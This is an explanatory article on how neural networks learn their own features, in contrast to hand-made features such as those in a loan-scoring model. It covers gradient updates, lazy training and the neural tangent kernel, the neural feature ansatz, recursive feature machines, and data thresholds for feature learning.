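# How neural networks learn their own features, and why those features must be reverse-engineered

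## Features and who chooses them

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity computed from the input that a model uses to produce its output. A credit model may use an applicant's debt divided by income, and a spam filter may use the number of links in a message. For decades, people wrote the formulas for features themselves before fitting a model to data, and inventing good ones became known as feature engineering. Neural networks, the models behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, compute intermediate quantities using formulas that the fitting procedure produces, rather than ones written by people. Researchers call this feature learning or representation learning.

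Anyone can find out what a developer's feature measures by looking up its formula, but a feature learned in training is a list of numbers without a label, so somebody has to work out what it measures.

### A loan-scoring model

According to FinRegLab, a US research group on financial technology, lenders' underwriting models group applicants by their relative likelihood of repayment, using data about their financial histories. The raw data are records of salary payments, card balances, and whether and when each instalment arrived.

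Suppose a developer boils the records down to two numbers. One is total debt divided by yearly income. The other is the number of late payments in the past two years. Both are developer-specified features, because a person fixed their formulas before any fitting took place. Write x for the raw records and φ₁(x) and φ₂(x) for the two numbers. The function that turns x into the list (φ₁(x), φ₂(x)) is the feature map. The developer also has to pick a functional form, meaning the kind of equation that links the features to the output. The plainest choice is a weighted sum:

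f(x) = a₀ + a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x)

The numbers a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the weights. Take some invented values: a₀ = 0.02, a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.08. An applicant with debts of 24,000, an income of 60,000 and one late payment has φ₁ = 0.4 and φ₂ = 1, so the output is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.22, which the lender can read as a 22% chance of default. (Real scoring models usually pass the sum through an S-shaped curve to keep it between 0 and 1. Leaving the curve out keeps the arithmetic short.)

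Dividing debt by income makes the effect of extra debt depend on what the applicant earns. An extra 6,000 of debt raises φ₁ by 0.1 for someone on 60,000 and by 0.3 for someone on 20,000. If the developer had supplied debt and income as two separate features, the weighted sum would add the same amount of risk for each extra 1,000 of debt at every income, whatever the weights. Lecture slides from LMU Munich recommend thinking of a fixed feature map as prior knowledge. The developer assumes that some weighted sum of the chosen features comes close to the truth, then uses the data to choose the weights.

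Training sets the weights. The lender collects past loans with known outcomes and labels each one 1 for default or 0 for repayment. A loss is a single number measuring how far the model's outputs are from the labels. A common loss adds up half the squared difference between output and label for every loan. If the applicant above defaulted, the difference is 0.78 and that loan adds 0.30 to the loss.

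Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight it computes a slope, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction. For a weighted sum with squared loss, the step has a simple form, which Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Single-layer Networks*, derive:

new weight = old weight + η × (label − output) × feature

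where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the defaulted loan moves a₁ from 0.3 to 0.331, a₂ from 0.08 to 0.158 and a₀ from 0.02 to 0.098 (the constant counts as the weight on a feature that always equals 1). The output for the same applicant climbs from 0.22 to 0.39, and that loan's share of the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.19. A training run repeats this over all the loans, many times. In this setting one could even skip the steps, since Bishop and Bishop also give an equation that yields the best weights directly. Either way, φ₁ is still debt divided by income at the end. Training had no means of touching it.

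### Letting training set the features

Fixed features can fall short when the thing to be predicted is complicated. A textbook from TU Delft names two remedies: add more of them, or replace them with functions that have adjustable parameters and fit those parameters too. A neural network takes the latter course. With one hidden layer it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where x is now a list of input numbers. Each term j in the sum contains one neuron, or hidden unit. The neuron multiplies every input by a weight of its own and adds up the results (that is wⱼ·x), adds a constant bⱼ, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function s. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input. (Usage varies: the University of Edinburgh's *Neural networks introduction* gives the name to the number that goes into s.) A popular choice of s is max(0, z), which leaves positive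 totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons with this s go by the name of rectified linear units.

Neurons that receive the same inputs and feed the same next step make up a layer, and their activations form a vector. Deeper networks stack several layers, each of which takes the activations of the layer below as its input. The function s must be nonlinear. If it were a straight line, each neuron would compute a weighted sum, and the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

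*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the layers between a network's input and its last layer are called "hidden" because the training data show what the last layer should output for each example, but not what the layers in between should output. The learning algorithm has to determine what those layers compute.

Now put the network beside the general form of the loan model:

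f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φⱼ(x)

The loan model and the network both add up features φⱼ(x) with weights aⱼ, and in the network φⱼ(x) is s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). The Edinburgh notes tell students who have already fitted weighted sums of S-shaped functions that they have met a neural network but did not fit it. The two models differ in which numbers training can change. Training changes only the aⱼ in the loan model, but in the network it also changes every wⱼ and bⱼ, and so it changes the features. Most of the network's numbers are inside the neurons, since a network with 20 inputs and 100 neurons has 2,100 numbers there and only 100 weights aⱼ in the final sum.

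In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not count the "feature analysers" in perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, as true hidden units. These units sat between input and output, but people set their incoming connections by hand, so they did not learn representations.

*Deep Feedforward Networks* lists three ways to get a feature map: use a very generic one, engineer one by hand, or learn one. A developer who chooses to learn it still picks the number of neurons, how the layers connect, and s. But they need to find only a suitable family of functions, whereas someone engineering features by hand must find the right function. Learning the features can also make the loss harder to minimize. For a weighted sum of fixed features with squared loss, the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest level. When w and b can change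 too, the surface may have many local minima, and where gradient descent ends up depends on where it started.

A network's inputs need not be raw either. *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025), a set of slides from FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, shows a credit-risk network in three stages: input features, "hidden features" and the score. A developer could supply debt divided by income as an input feature, and the network could learn hidden features from it. The distinction between developer-specified and learned therefore applies to individual features, and one model can contain both kinds. FICO sells a product meant to make the hidden stage readable, so it has a commercial interest in the slides' claim that ordinary networks are very hard to interpret, though few people in the field would disagree with that claim.

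### A test for a learned feature

Learned and developer-specified features can have identical equations, so they have to be distinguished by where their formulas came from. The test keeps everything that people decided fixed, including the code, the available inputs, the functional form, and even the seed that sets the program's random choices. If different training data or labels could still have changed a feature's formula, the feature is learned, or endogenous ("determined inside the process"); otherwise, it is developer-specified.

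The test applies to a feature's formula, not its value. Debt divided by income is 0.4 for one applicant and 0.9 for the next, but the formula would be the same if every repaid loan in the file had defaulted and every defaulted loan had been repaid.

Applying the test to some preprocessing steps takes judgement. MIT's *Feature representation* (2022), a chapter of course notes, recommends standardizing numerical inputs by subtracting the training-set average and dividing by the standard deviation. Both numbers come from the data, so under a strict reading of the test, a standardized income is a learned feature. That seems a bit silly, because the developer chose the formula, the data supplied only two numbers, and the labels had no influence. It is more useful to treat the test as a matter of degree and ask how much of the formula the data determine and whether the labels play any part.

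Developers also use data to choose features. According to the LMU Munich slides, people in online advertising keep adding and removing handcrafted features, which improves predictions over the long run. Developers specify all the features used in any single training run, but over several years, clicks affect which features employees keep. It would be odd to call that training in the ordinary sense, since each person who adds a feature has to write its formula down.

 

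The lecture slides *Neural networks* describe a common practice of training a network on one large task, freezing it, and using the activations of its last hidden layer as features for other tasks. The network learned those features from the original data, but for the new task they are as fixed as debt divided by income, so one has to specify the training run when applying the test.

### Cases between the extremes

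A developer may write a list of candidate features and have a program use the data to choose among them. For example, the developer writes thirty formulas, and the program keeps the eight that predict best. The features are developer-specified because the formulas would be the same on any data, but which ones end up in the model depends on the data. Thirty candidates have about a billion subsets, and finding the best subset is NP-hard, as LMU Munich notes, which means that no fast general method is known. In practice, programs search greedily, for instance by repeatedly dropping the feature whose removal raises the loss least.

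Software can also generate the list of features. *Enhancing Credit Risk Models at Revolut by combining Deep Feature Synthesis* (Krisciunas, 2025) describes how this was done for a credit scorecard at the financial company Revolut. Deep Feature Synthesis stacks simple operations such as counts, averages and maxima across linked tables, and might produce "the average, over an applicant's accounts, of the largest withdrawal from each". ("Deep" refers to the stacking; the method does not use a neural network.) A selection step then keeps the candidates that add most to the scorecard. The generating step uses the layout of the tables and does not use the labels, so it produces a very long list of the earlier kind.

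Other search programs use the labels to guide the search, mutating and recombining the formulas that predict best so far. The resulting formula depends on the data, so it is fair to call it learned. The program is still selecting from a list, namely all the formulas it could have written, but so is a neural network, whose "list" contains every possible setting of w and b. The difference between methods is whether a person ever wrote, or could have read through, the candidates.

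Decision trees learn features by combining tests on attributes. A tree might test whether debt divided by income exceeds 0.43, then whether there were two or more late payments, and it gives a prediction at the end of each path. Each path defines a feature that equals 1 for applicants who follow it and 0 for everyone else. Training picks the thresholds and the combinations of tests, so different labels would have led to different paths. But the developer still supplies the attributes. A standard tree that receives debt and income separately cannot test their ratio directly and can only approximate it with a series of thresholds on debt or income. Because the tests are restricted to supplied attributes, anyone can read the resulting tree.

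A tree also needs roughly one set of parameters for each region of input space it can tell apart, according to *Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). A neural network can use the same neurons for many regions, so ten neurons, each either on or off, can distinguish up to 1,024 regions, given enough inputs. The difference is extreme for counting. Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, points out that a sum easily gives the number of ones among 50 yes-or-no inputs, whereas a tree has to branch on all 2⁵⁰ combinations of them.

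Kernel methods, of which the support vector machine is the best known, go the other way and use an enormous feature map that stays fixed. A kernel k(u, v) measures how similar two inputs are, and it equals the result of multiplying two feature lists entry by entry and adding up. Take k(u, v) = (u·v)² with two inputs. Expanding the square gives

u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂²

which is what one gets from the feature map φ(u) = (u₁², √2·u₁u₂, u₂²). The computer never has to write the list out, so the list can be as long as one likes. For the popular Gaussian kernel it is infinite. The model predicts with f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples xᵢ, and training sets the αᵢ.

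The developer chooses a kernel's features in the sense that matters most, because the labels affect only the weights. Whether the training inputs affect the features depends on the description. The MIT notes present the Gaussian kernel as one feature per training example, each measuring closeness to that example, so the features change when the training inputs change. The infinite list of features behind the kernel stays fixed. Bengio and colleagues describe the developer's role as a limitation, because somebody has to define a suitable notion of similarity in advance. They add that learning a representation and placing a kernel machine on top of it is equivalent to learning the kernel.

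Some networks have hidden units that are never trained. A program draws every wⱼ and bⱼ at random, freezes them, and fits only the aⱼ. The neural network equation still describes the result, but by the test its features are developer-specified, since with the seed held constant no data could have altered them. Yet nobody chose neuron 37 to measure anything, and its formula is as opaque as any that training produces. A path through a small tree, by contrast, is learned but readable. Who set a formula is therefore a separate question from whether anyone understands it.

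### One target, built by hand and by neurons

A small example shows the two routes. Let x₁ be +1 if an applicant claims a steady salary and −1 if the applicant claims seasonal work. Let x₂ be +1 if the applicant's bank deposits are regular and −1 if they are not. The lender wants to know whether the claim and the deposits agree, so the target is the product x₁·x₂, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they do not.

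No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ fits this, even with a constant. If a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ did, adding its outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would cancel a₁ and a₂ and leave 2a₀, which would have to equal 1 + 1 = 2. Adding its outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would also leave 2a₀, which would have to equal −2, a contradiction. The best fit by squared error sets all the weights to zero and outputs 0 for everyone. This problem is a version of "exclusive or" (XOR), the standard teaching example in the field. The standard example uses inputs of 0 and 1, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the best weighted sum for it outputs 0.5 everywhere.

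A developer who notices the problem can add the product as a third feature, φ₃(x) = x₁·x₂, give it a weight of 1 and set the other weights to zero. Fleuret's *Linear separability and feature design* does the same for the 0-and-1 version by mapping each input pair to (x₁, x₂, x₁·x₂), so that a plane separates the two classes. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already noted in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units must rely on the coding it receives from outside, and that it can solve XOR once someone adds a feature that detects when both inputs are on.

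Neurons can manage without the extra column. For any number z, max(0, z) + max(0, −z) equals |z|, so two rectified units make an absolute value. And on these four inputs

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2·x₁·x₂

Four rectified units are therefore enough. The output adds half of each of the units built on x₁ + x₂ and subtracts half of each of the units built on x₁ − x₂:

| x₁, x₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | max(0, −x₁ − x₂) | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Output |
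|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each unit responds to exactly one of the four cases. Nothing in the network multiplies x₁ by x₂, although the output matches the product every time.

The network's output equals the product on these four inputs, but not on others such as x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, where the product is 6 and the network outputs (5 − 1)/2 = 2. So two features can agree on all the training data and still be different quantities. The network also doesn't need all four units. The two that make |x₁ + x₂| are enough if the final sum includes a constant of −1, because |x₁ + x₂| − 1 also equals the product on all four inputs.

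The arithmetic shows that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them. *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that in practice it would usually not find such clean whole numbers. The example still makes the test concrete. If the labels were replaced with x₁ alone, the developer's third column would still be the product, now with a weight of zero, but training on the new labels would generally give the neurons different weights and therefore different formulas.

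### How the subject got its names

According to Heaton, feature engineering began with attempts to transform data to better suit linear regression. In 1964, the statisticians George Box and David Cox published a landmark method for choosing a suitable power function. Learned features took hold in 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues published back-propagation, an efficient way to compute the slopes that gradient descent needs for every weight in a layered network. They wrote that its ability to create useful new features distinguished it from earlier, simpler procedures. They also acknowledged that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants.

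For the next twenty years, hand-built features remained the norm in fields such as speech and vision. Bengio and colleagues date the beginnings of deep learning to 2006, when networks with several layers overtook support vector machines at recognising handwritten digits. In 2012 Microsoft released a speech system based on deep learning. Its word error rate on one benchmark was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for the best earlier type of model trained on the same recordings. That same year, a deep network cut the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 26.1% to 15.3%.

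In their 2013 journal review, Bengio and colleagues called this work representation learning and noted that others called it deep learning or feature learning. The field had just gained its own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. They objected to feature engineering mostly because of the labour involved. They wrote that it took up much of the effort in real applications and was needed because existing algorithms could not extract the relevant information from data unaided.

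Lenders were late to adopt learned features. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a chapter in an online textbook on credit scoring, attributes the demise of many neural credit scorers of the 1990s to the engineering burden, which it says free software libraries have lifted. Lenders have since begun to replace handcrafted features with learned ones for streams of card and account transactions, although the chapter cautions that deep learning is usually not the better method for credit scoring.

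## How training builds features

Gradient descent updates a hidden unit's weights by nearly the same rule it used for the loan model, where each weight changed by the learning rate times the error times the feature it multiplied. A hidden unit's weights are one step further from the output, so their rule has two more factors, which determine which examples shape each unit.

### The update for one hidden unit

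Take the network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with the same squared loss as before, now averaged over the training examples. A small change in wⱼ changes the total going into unit j, which changes the unit's activation, which changes the output, which changes the loss. The chain rule multiplies the four rates. The total changes with wⱼ at the rate x, the activation changes with the total at the rate s′ (the slope of s), the output changes with the activation at the rate aⱼ, and the loss changes with the output at the rate −(y − f(x)). Gradient descent steps against the slope, so the minus sign cancels:

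change in wⱼ = η × average of (y − f(x)) · aⱼ · s′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) · x

The residual y − f(x) is positive where the output is too low and negative where it is too high. An example the network already fits contributes nothing. The labels enter the formula only through the residual, which is the same for every unit in the layer.

The sign of aⱼ determines whether unit j should become more or less active to reduce the error. If the output is too low, the unit should become more active on that example when aⱼ is positive and less active when aⱼ is negative. For a rectified unit, the slope s′ is 1 when its total input is positive and 0 otherwise, so only examples that activate the unit can change its weights. The last factor, x, gives the direction of the weight change. When aⱼ is positive, the weights move towards inputs where the output was too low and away from inputs where it was too high.

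Different labels give different residuals, which push wⱼ elsewhere, and the unit ends up measuring something else.

### Three steps by hand

This example follows one rectified unit as it trains on the earlier target y = x₁·x₂, whose four inputs are equally common. The unit starts at w = (0.6, 0.4), with a = 1, a learning rate of 0.8 and no constant b. To keep the arithmetic short, we hold the residual at y, as if the whole network's output were still zero. Each step then averages y·x over the four inputs, counting those that leave the unit off as zero.

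| Step | Weights before | Inputs that switch the unit on | Average of y·x | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (1.0, 0.8) |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.8) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.2) |

In step 1, the input (1, 1) has label 1 and contributes (1, 1), and the input (1, −1) has label −1 and contributes (−1, 1). These contributions add up to (0, 2), so the average over four inputs is (0, 0.5). Scaling this average by the learning rate increases the second weight by 0.4.

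At the start, the unit's activation was 1.0 on (1, 1) and 0.2 on one of the mixed inputs. After three steps, it is 2.2 on (1, 1) and still 0.2 on one mixed input. Apart from that small response, the unit now detects when both inputs are positive, though nobody wrote a formula for this.

If only the labels change, to y = x₁, the weights move from the same start to (1.0, 0.4), then (1.4, 0.4), then (1.8, 0.4), and the unit detects "x₁ positive" instead. With the original labels but a = −1, the weights reach (1.0, −0.8) after four steps, and the unit detects "x₁ positive, x₂ negative". So two units with identical starting weights can specialise in different cases because they enter the final sum with different signs.

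Holding the residual at y is unrealistic, because in real training the residual shrinks as the fit improves. If this unit were the entire network, its output on (1, 1) would already be the correct value, 1.0, so that input would stop changing the weights. The weights would then oscillate around (0.5, 0.5) without growing. The unit would still detect "both inputs positive", but the strengthening shown in the table happens only while there is error left to reduce. The example also keeps a fixed, whereas training normally changes it along with the weights.

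### Fitting the data with features that barely move

The update rule gives a direction for each step, but a network can fit its data while every hidden feature barely moves from its random starting point. Suppose a network has m hidden units, and the developer multiplies the final sum by 1/√m. This is a natural choice because a sum of m terms with random signs has a size of about √m, so the factor keeps the initial output at a sensible size. If fitting the data requires shifting the output by 1 and all the units' changes push the same way, each activation has to change by only 1/√m, which is 0.001 for a million units. With a factor of 1/m, each activation would have to change by about 1, however many units there were.

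Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and traced it to scale rather than to width as such. They took a general model whose output starts at zero and multiplied that output by a large number α. Over a fixed training time, the weights then moved by an amount of order 1/α, and the model behaved like its linear approximation around the starting weights:

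f(x) ≈ starting output + Σ (change in weight) × (slope of f(x) with respect to that weight, at the start)

Like the loan model, this is a weighted sum of fixed features, with one feature for every weight in the network. The features are the slopes, which are determined by the network's random starting weights.

The same picture has a kernel form. Define

Θ(x, x′) = Σ over all weights θ of (∂f(x)/∂θ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

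The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how much a correction to the output on x′ also shifts the output on x. When the training steps are very small, the output on any input x changes at a rate equal to the learning rate η times the average, over the training examples xᵢ, of the residual on xᵢ times Θ(x, xᵢ). In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights change. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that in the limit of infinite width, with suitable scaling, Θ stays constant throughout training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel in three lines and argues that this limit "cannot be the crux of deep learning", because once the kernel is frozen, nothing that happens inside the network affects learning.

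By the earlier test, then, a perfectly lazy network learns no features, just like a network whose hidden units stay frozen at random values.

Networks usually perform worse in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks trained this way did no better than some classical linear methods. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained two networks to tell whether a face is wearing glasses, one with its first layer frozen at random values. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the network with a trained first layer made far fewer errors on new ones, and its largest first-layer weights traced the outline of a pair of glasses.

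Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a broad family of rules for scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with width. They proved that, in the infinite-width limit, any rule in the family that keeps training stable and lets the output change leads either to hidden activations that change during training or to training with a fixed kernel, but never both. The standard rule in common software gives a fixed kernel, because stability requires its learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/width. Yang and Hu proposed another rule, the maximal update parametrization, under which training changes the features at any width. They tested both limits on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that training should place close together for similar words. With a fixed kernel, the vectors for American cities and states were randomly mixed, while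 in the feature-learning limit the two groups separated.

Real networks mostly use the standard rule and learn features anyway. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) plausibly attributes this to their finite width and to training steps larger than the infinite-width analysis allows. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that a simplified form of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words, moved further from kernel behaviour as it got wider. It also cites earlier work showing that the kernel theory needs networks orders of magnitude wider than they are deep. The lazy regime therefore probably describes today's language models poorly, though *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats the regime's boundary as depending on initial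 scale, learning rate and width together.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disagrees, arguing that one can define features that do evolve in the lazy regime, because tiny changes in a vast number of neurons can add up. That seems right for the layer as a whole. But each neuron's formula would still be close to its random starting point, so somebody inspecting neurons one at a time would learn very little about the task.

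### A formula for which inputs gain weight

The update rule describes one step. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a formula for where the steps lead. It uses the gradient ∇f(x), the list of rates at which the model's output changes as each input number changes. Multiplying every entry of the list by every other gives a square table, the outer product, and averaging the tables over the training examples gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

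AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry of the table is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input. The other entries show whether the output tends to respond to two inputs in the same way or in opposite ways. The table determines the direction, or weighted combination of inputs, along which a small change moves the output most.

Now stack the weight vectors wⱼ of a layer as the rows of a matrix W. In the table WᵀW, each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights that the layer's units put on one input. The neural feature ansatz ("ansatz" is a physicist's word for an educated guess at the form of an answer) holds that the two tables match in a trained network:

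WᵀW ∝ AGOPᵖ

for some power p above zero. The original version had p = 1. For deeper layers, the gradient is with respect to the numbers entering that layer. Put loosely, training gives large weights to whatever the output is sensitive to.

The formula holds for the hand-built network that computes x₁·x₂ with four rectified units. Its weight vectors are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so WᵀW has 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. On the input (1, 1), the output has gradient (½, ½), using the common convention that a rectified unit has slope zero at exactly zero. Averaging over the four inputs gives an AGOP with ¼s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If the network had eight more inputs that it ignored, both matrices would gain rows and columns of zeros.

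In trained networks the match is approximate but often close. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured a correlation of at least 0.97 for the first layer on four tasks with photographs of faces. Across 121 sets of tabular data, with networks of five hidden layers, the median correlation was above 0.85. (They started the first layer near zero, which helps, since leftover random weights blur the match.)

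If training amplifies whichever inputs affect the output, it should also amplify misleading inputs that happen to correlate with the label. The same researchers examined a network that judged whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, with 90.79% accuracy. The AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

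### Where the ansatz fails, and its rival

The evidence for the ansatz was mostly experimental at first, with proofs only for restricted cases such as training on a single example from zero weights. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) extended the proofs to deep linear networks, which stack layers without any nonlinear function between them. For L layers, the power is p = 1/L. The result is exact throughout training if the steps are infinitely small and the layers start balanced, meaning the weight tables of neighbouring layers match in a particular way. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, reduces the mismatch exponentially towards zero.

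With nonlinear units the ansatz can fail, even for a network that fits perfectly. Tansley and colleagues give the example f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with the inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. Two rectified units compute it exactly, one per input, so WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. But both inputs are positive a quarter of the time, and then the output responds to both at once, so the AGOP is ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. No positive power of that matrix has zeros off the diagonal, as WᵀW does. Adding a third unit with weights (1, 1) and a = 0 makes the ansatz hold, even though the unit has no effect on the output. This fix is a bit artificial, because weight decay would shrink such a unit away.

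Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a formula they could derive. Suppose training includes weight decay of strength λ and has reached a point where W no longer changes. The data's pull on W must then exactly cancel the shrinkage, so λW equals minus the slope of the data loss. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ

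where h(xᵢ) is the list of numbers entering the layer on example i and ∇ₕℓᵢ says how the loss on that example changes with those numbers. Unlike the AGOP, this involves the loss and therefore the labels directly.

They also built a case where the two formulas disagree. The target was 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs were exactly (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the AGOP. The network still has to represent x₃x₄ for the rare other inputs, and because that term's coefficient is fifty times larger, it takes most of the weight. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity of WᵀW to the AGOP was below 0.068, while its similarity to the theorem's formula was 0.994.

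This is only weak evidence against the ansatz, because real data do not look like this. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also show that for a common class of kernels the two formulas have the same structure, which helps explain why the ansatz usually works. Their own formula must hold once training with weight decay stops changing the weights, whatever the features are. In their image experiments it matched the weights poorly for most of training and very well at the end. It is therefore the safer description of finished features, while the ansatz remains the more useful guess about features that are still forming.

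### Learning features without a neural network

The AGOP needs only a model with gradients, so it can give learned features to a method that normally has none. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with kernel machines and called the result a recursive feature machine. It predicts from similarities to the training examples, using a kernel such as

K(x, z) = exp(−γ · distance between x and z), where distance² = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)

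where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The table M starts with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so every input counts equally. The procedure fits the kernel machine, computes the AGOP of the fitted function, puts it in place of M and fits again, for a handful of rounds. If the output barely responds to some input, differences in that input stop counting towards the distance.

On the 121 tabular datasets, this method reached an average accuracy of 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel with M left unchanged and 79.37% for neural networks. It took 40 minutes, while the networks took 5 hours. On twelve tasks with photographs of faces, the leading direction in M was nearly the same as the leading direction in a trained network's first layer, with a correlation above 0.99. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with their own formula and got almost identical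 accuracy.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) showed in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* that recursive feature machines, when restricted to linear models, generalise iteratively reweighted least squares, a classical statistical method for finding solutions that use few variables. Researchers have since used recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026).

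The method reproduces only part of what networks do. The matrix M reweights the raw inputs, as a first layer does, but the method does not build features from other features. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) found that recursive feature machines did much worse than networks on arithmetic problems when the labels were noisy or unevenly distributed, or when the numbers had a complicated encoding. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap, which suggests that the AGOP step was not always the cause.

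### Why a few hidden directions save data

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and the label is the product of two hidden quantities, each a weighted sum of the inputs. A developer who does not know the weights could supply every square and every product of two inputs as 500,500 fixed features, but a few thousand examples would be too few to determine most of the weights on those features. A model that can learn the two weighted sums has to estimate about 2,000 weights, plus a function of two variables.

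Recursive feature machines can also find the relevant inputs from fewer examples than there are possible sets of inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used labels that depended on the product of a few inputs out of 50. When the product involved four inputs, the machines identified the right four from 50,000 examples, although there are 230,300 possible sets of four. For two inputs, the researchers used 500 examples.

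The advantage depends on there being structure to find. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) worked out exactly how a single gradient step changes very wide linear networks. For each layer, they computed the similarity between the activations on every pair of training examples. The step changes each pair's similarity by adding the product of two numbers, one for each example. An example's number is the sum of its similarities to all the training examples, weighted by their labels. Examples that resemble others with the same kind of label therefore become more alike. The effect grows with depth and, compared with layer 1, is five times as strong in layer 2 and fourteen times as strong in layer 3.

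They then used the updated similarities for prediction. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, the step gave no advantage over a well-tuned model with the original features. It helped when the inputs varied unusually strongly along one direction and the target depended on that direction. This is a hard test for feature learning because the target was a weighted sum, which the original features could already express. With nonlinear targets, networks can benefit from learning the direction the target depends on, even if the inputs alone don't reveal it.

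### How much data it takes to find them

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculated how many examples gradient descent needs in that nonlinear case. They let the number of examples n and the number of inputs d grow together and tracked the ratio n/d. The inputs are independent bell-curve noise, the label depends on a small fixed number of directions, and the network has one hidden layer.

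Training finds a direction easily when an input's position along it correlates with the label, or with some function of the label. A suitably weighted average of the inputs then already points that way, so a few gradient steps are enough to find the direction. Symmetry makes other directions hard to find. If the label is z², where z is the position along a hidden direction, then z and −z have the same label and cancel in the average. The product x₁·x₂ has the same problem, since the average of y·x over its four inputs is (0, 0). The unit in the worked example avoided this because its gate shut out half the inputs and because the inputs had no irrelevant coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, a random weight vector typically has only about 3% of its length along any particular direction, so the gate initially creates very little imbalance between z and −z.

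According to Montanari and Wang, gradient descent first learns the easy directions and then stalls where the loss surface is nearly flat. To get further, it needs a direction that lines up with the hard one and along which the surface curves downwards. With too few examples, no such direction exists. For a single unit with a smooth version of the rectifier, learning z², they predict a threshold of about 6.0 examples per input, and simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs matched this. A method designed for this kind of problem needs only 0.5 examples per input. With 1,000 inputs, the network would need about 6,000 examples, while the other method could need only 500.

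The theory also explains grokking, in which a network fits its training data first and does well on new data only much later. In a run with 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell while the unit still pointed in the wrong direction. The unit then turned towards the hidden direction, and performance on new data improved abruptly. This delay is longer when the ratio of examples to inputs is closer to the threshold.

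The proof covers the curvature of the loss surface after a fixed number of steps. The claim that this curvature governs what happens later rests on a heuristic argument, which the simulations support. The final weights aⱼ also stay fixed during training, and the threshold depends on the loss, the nonlinear function and the starting point. The value 6.0 is therefore specific to one small model, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a language model, whose inputs are far from independent noise.

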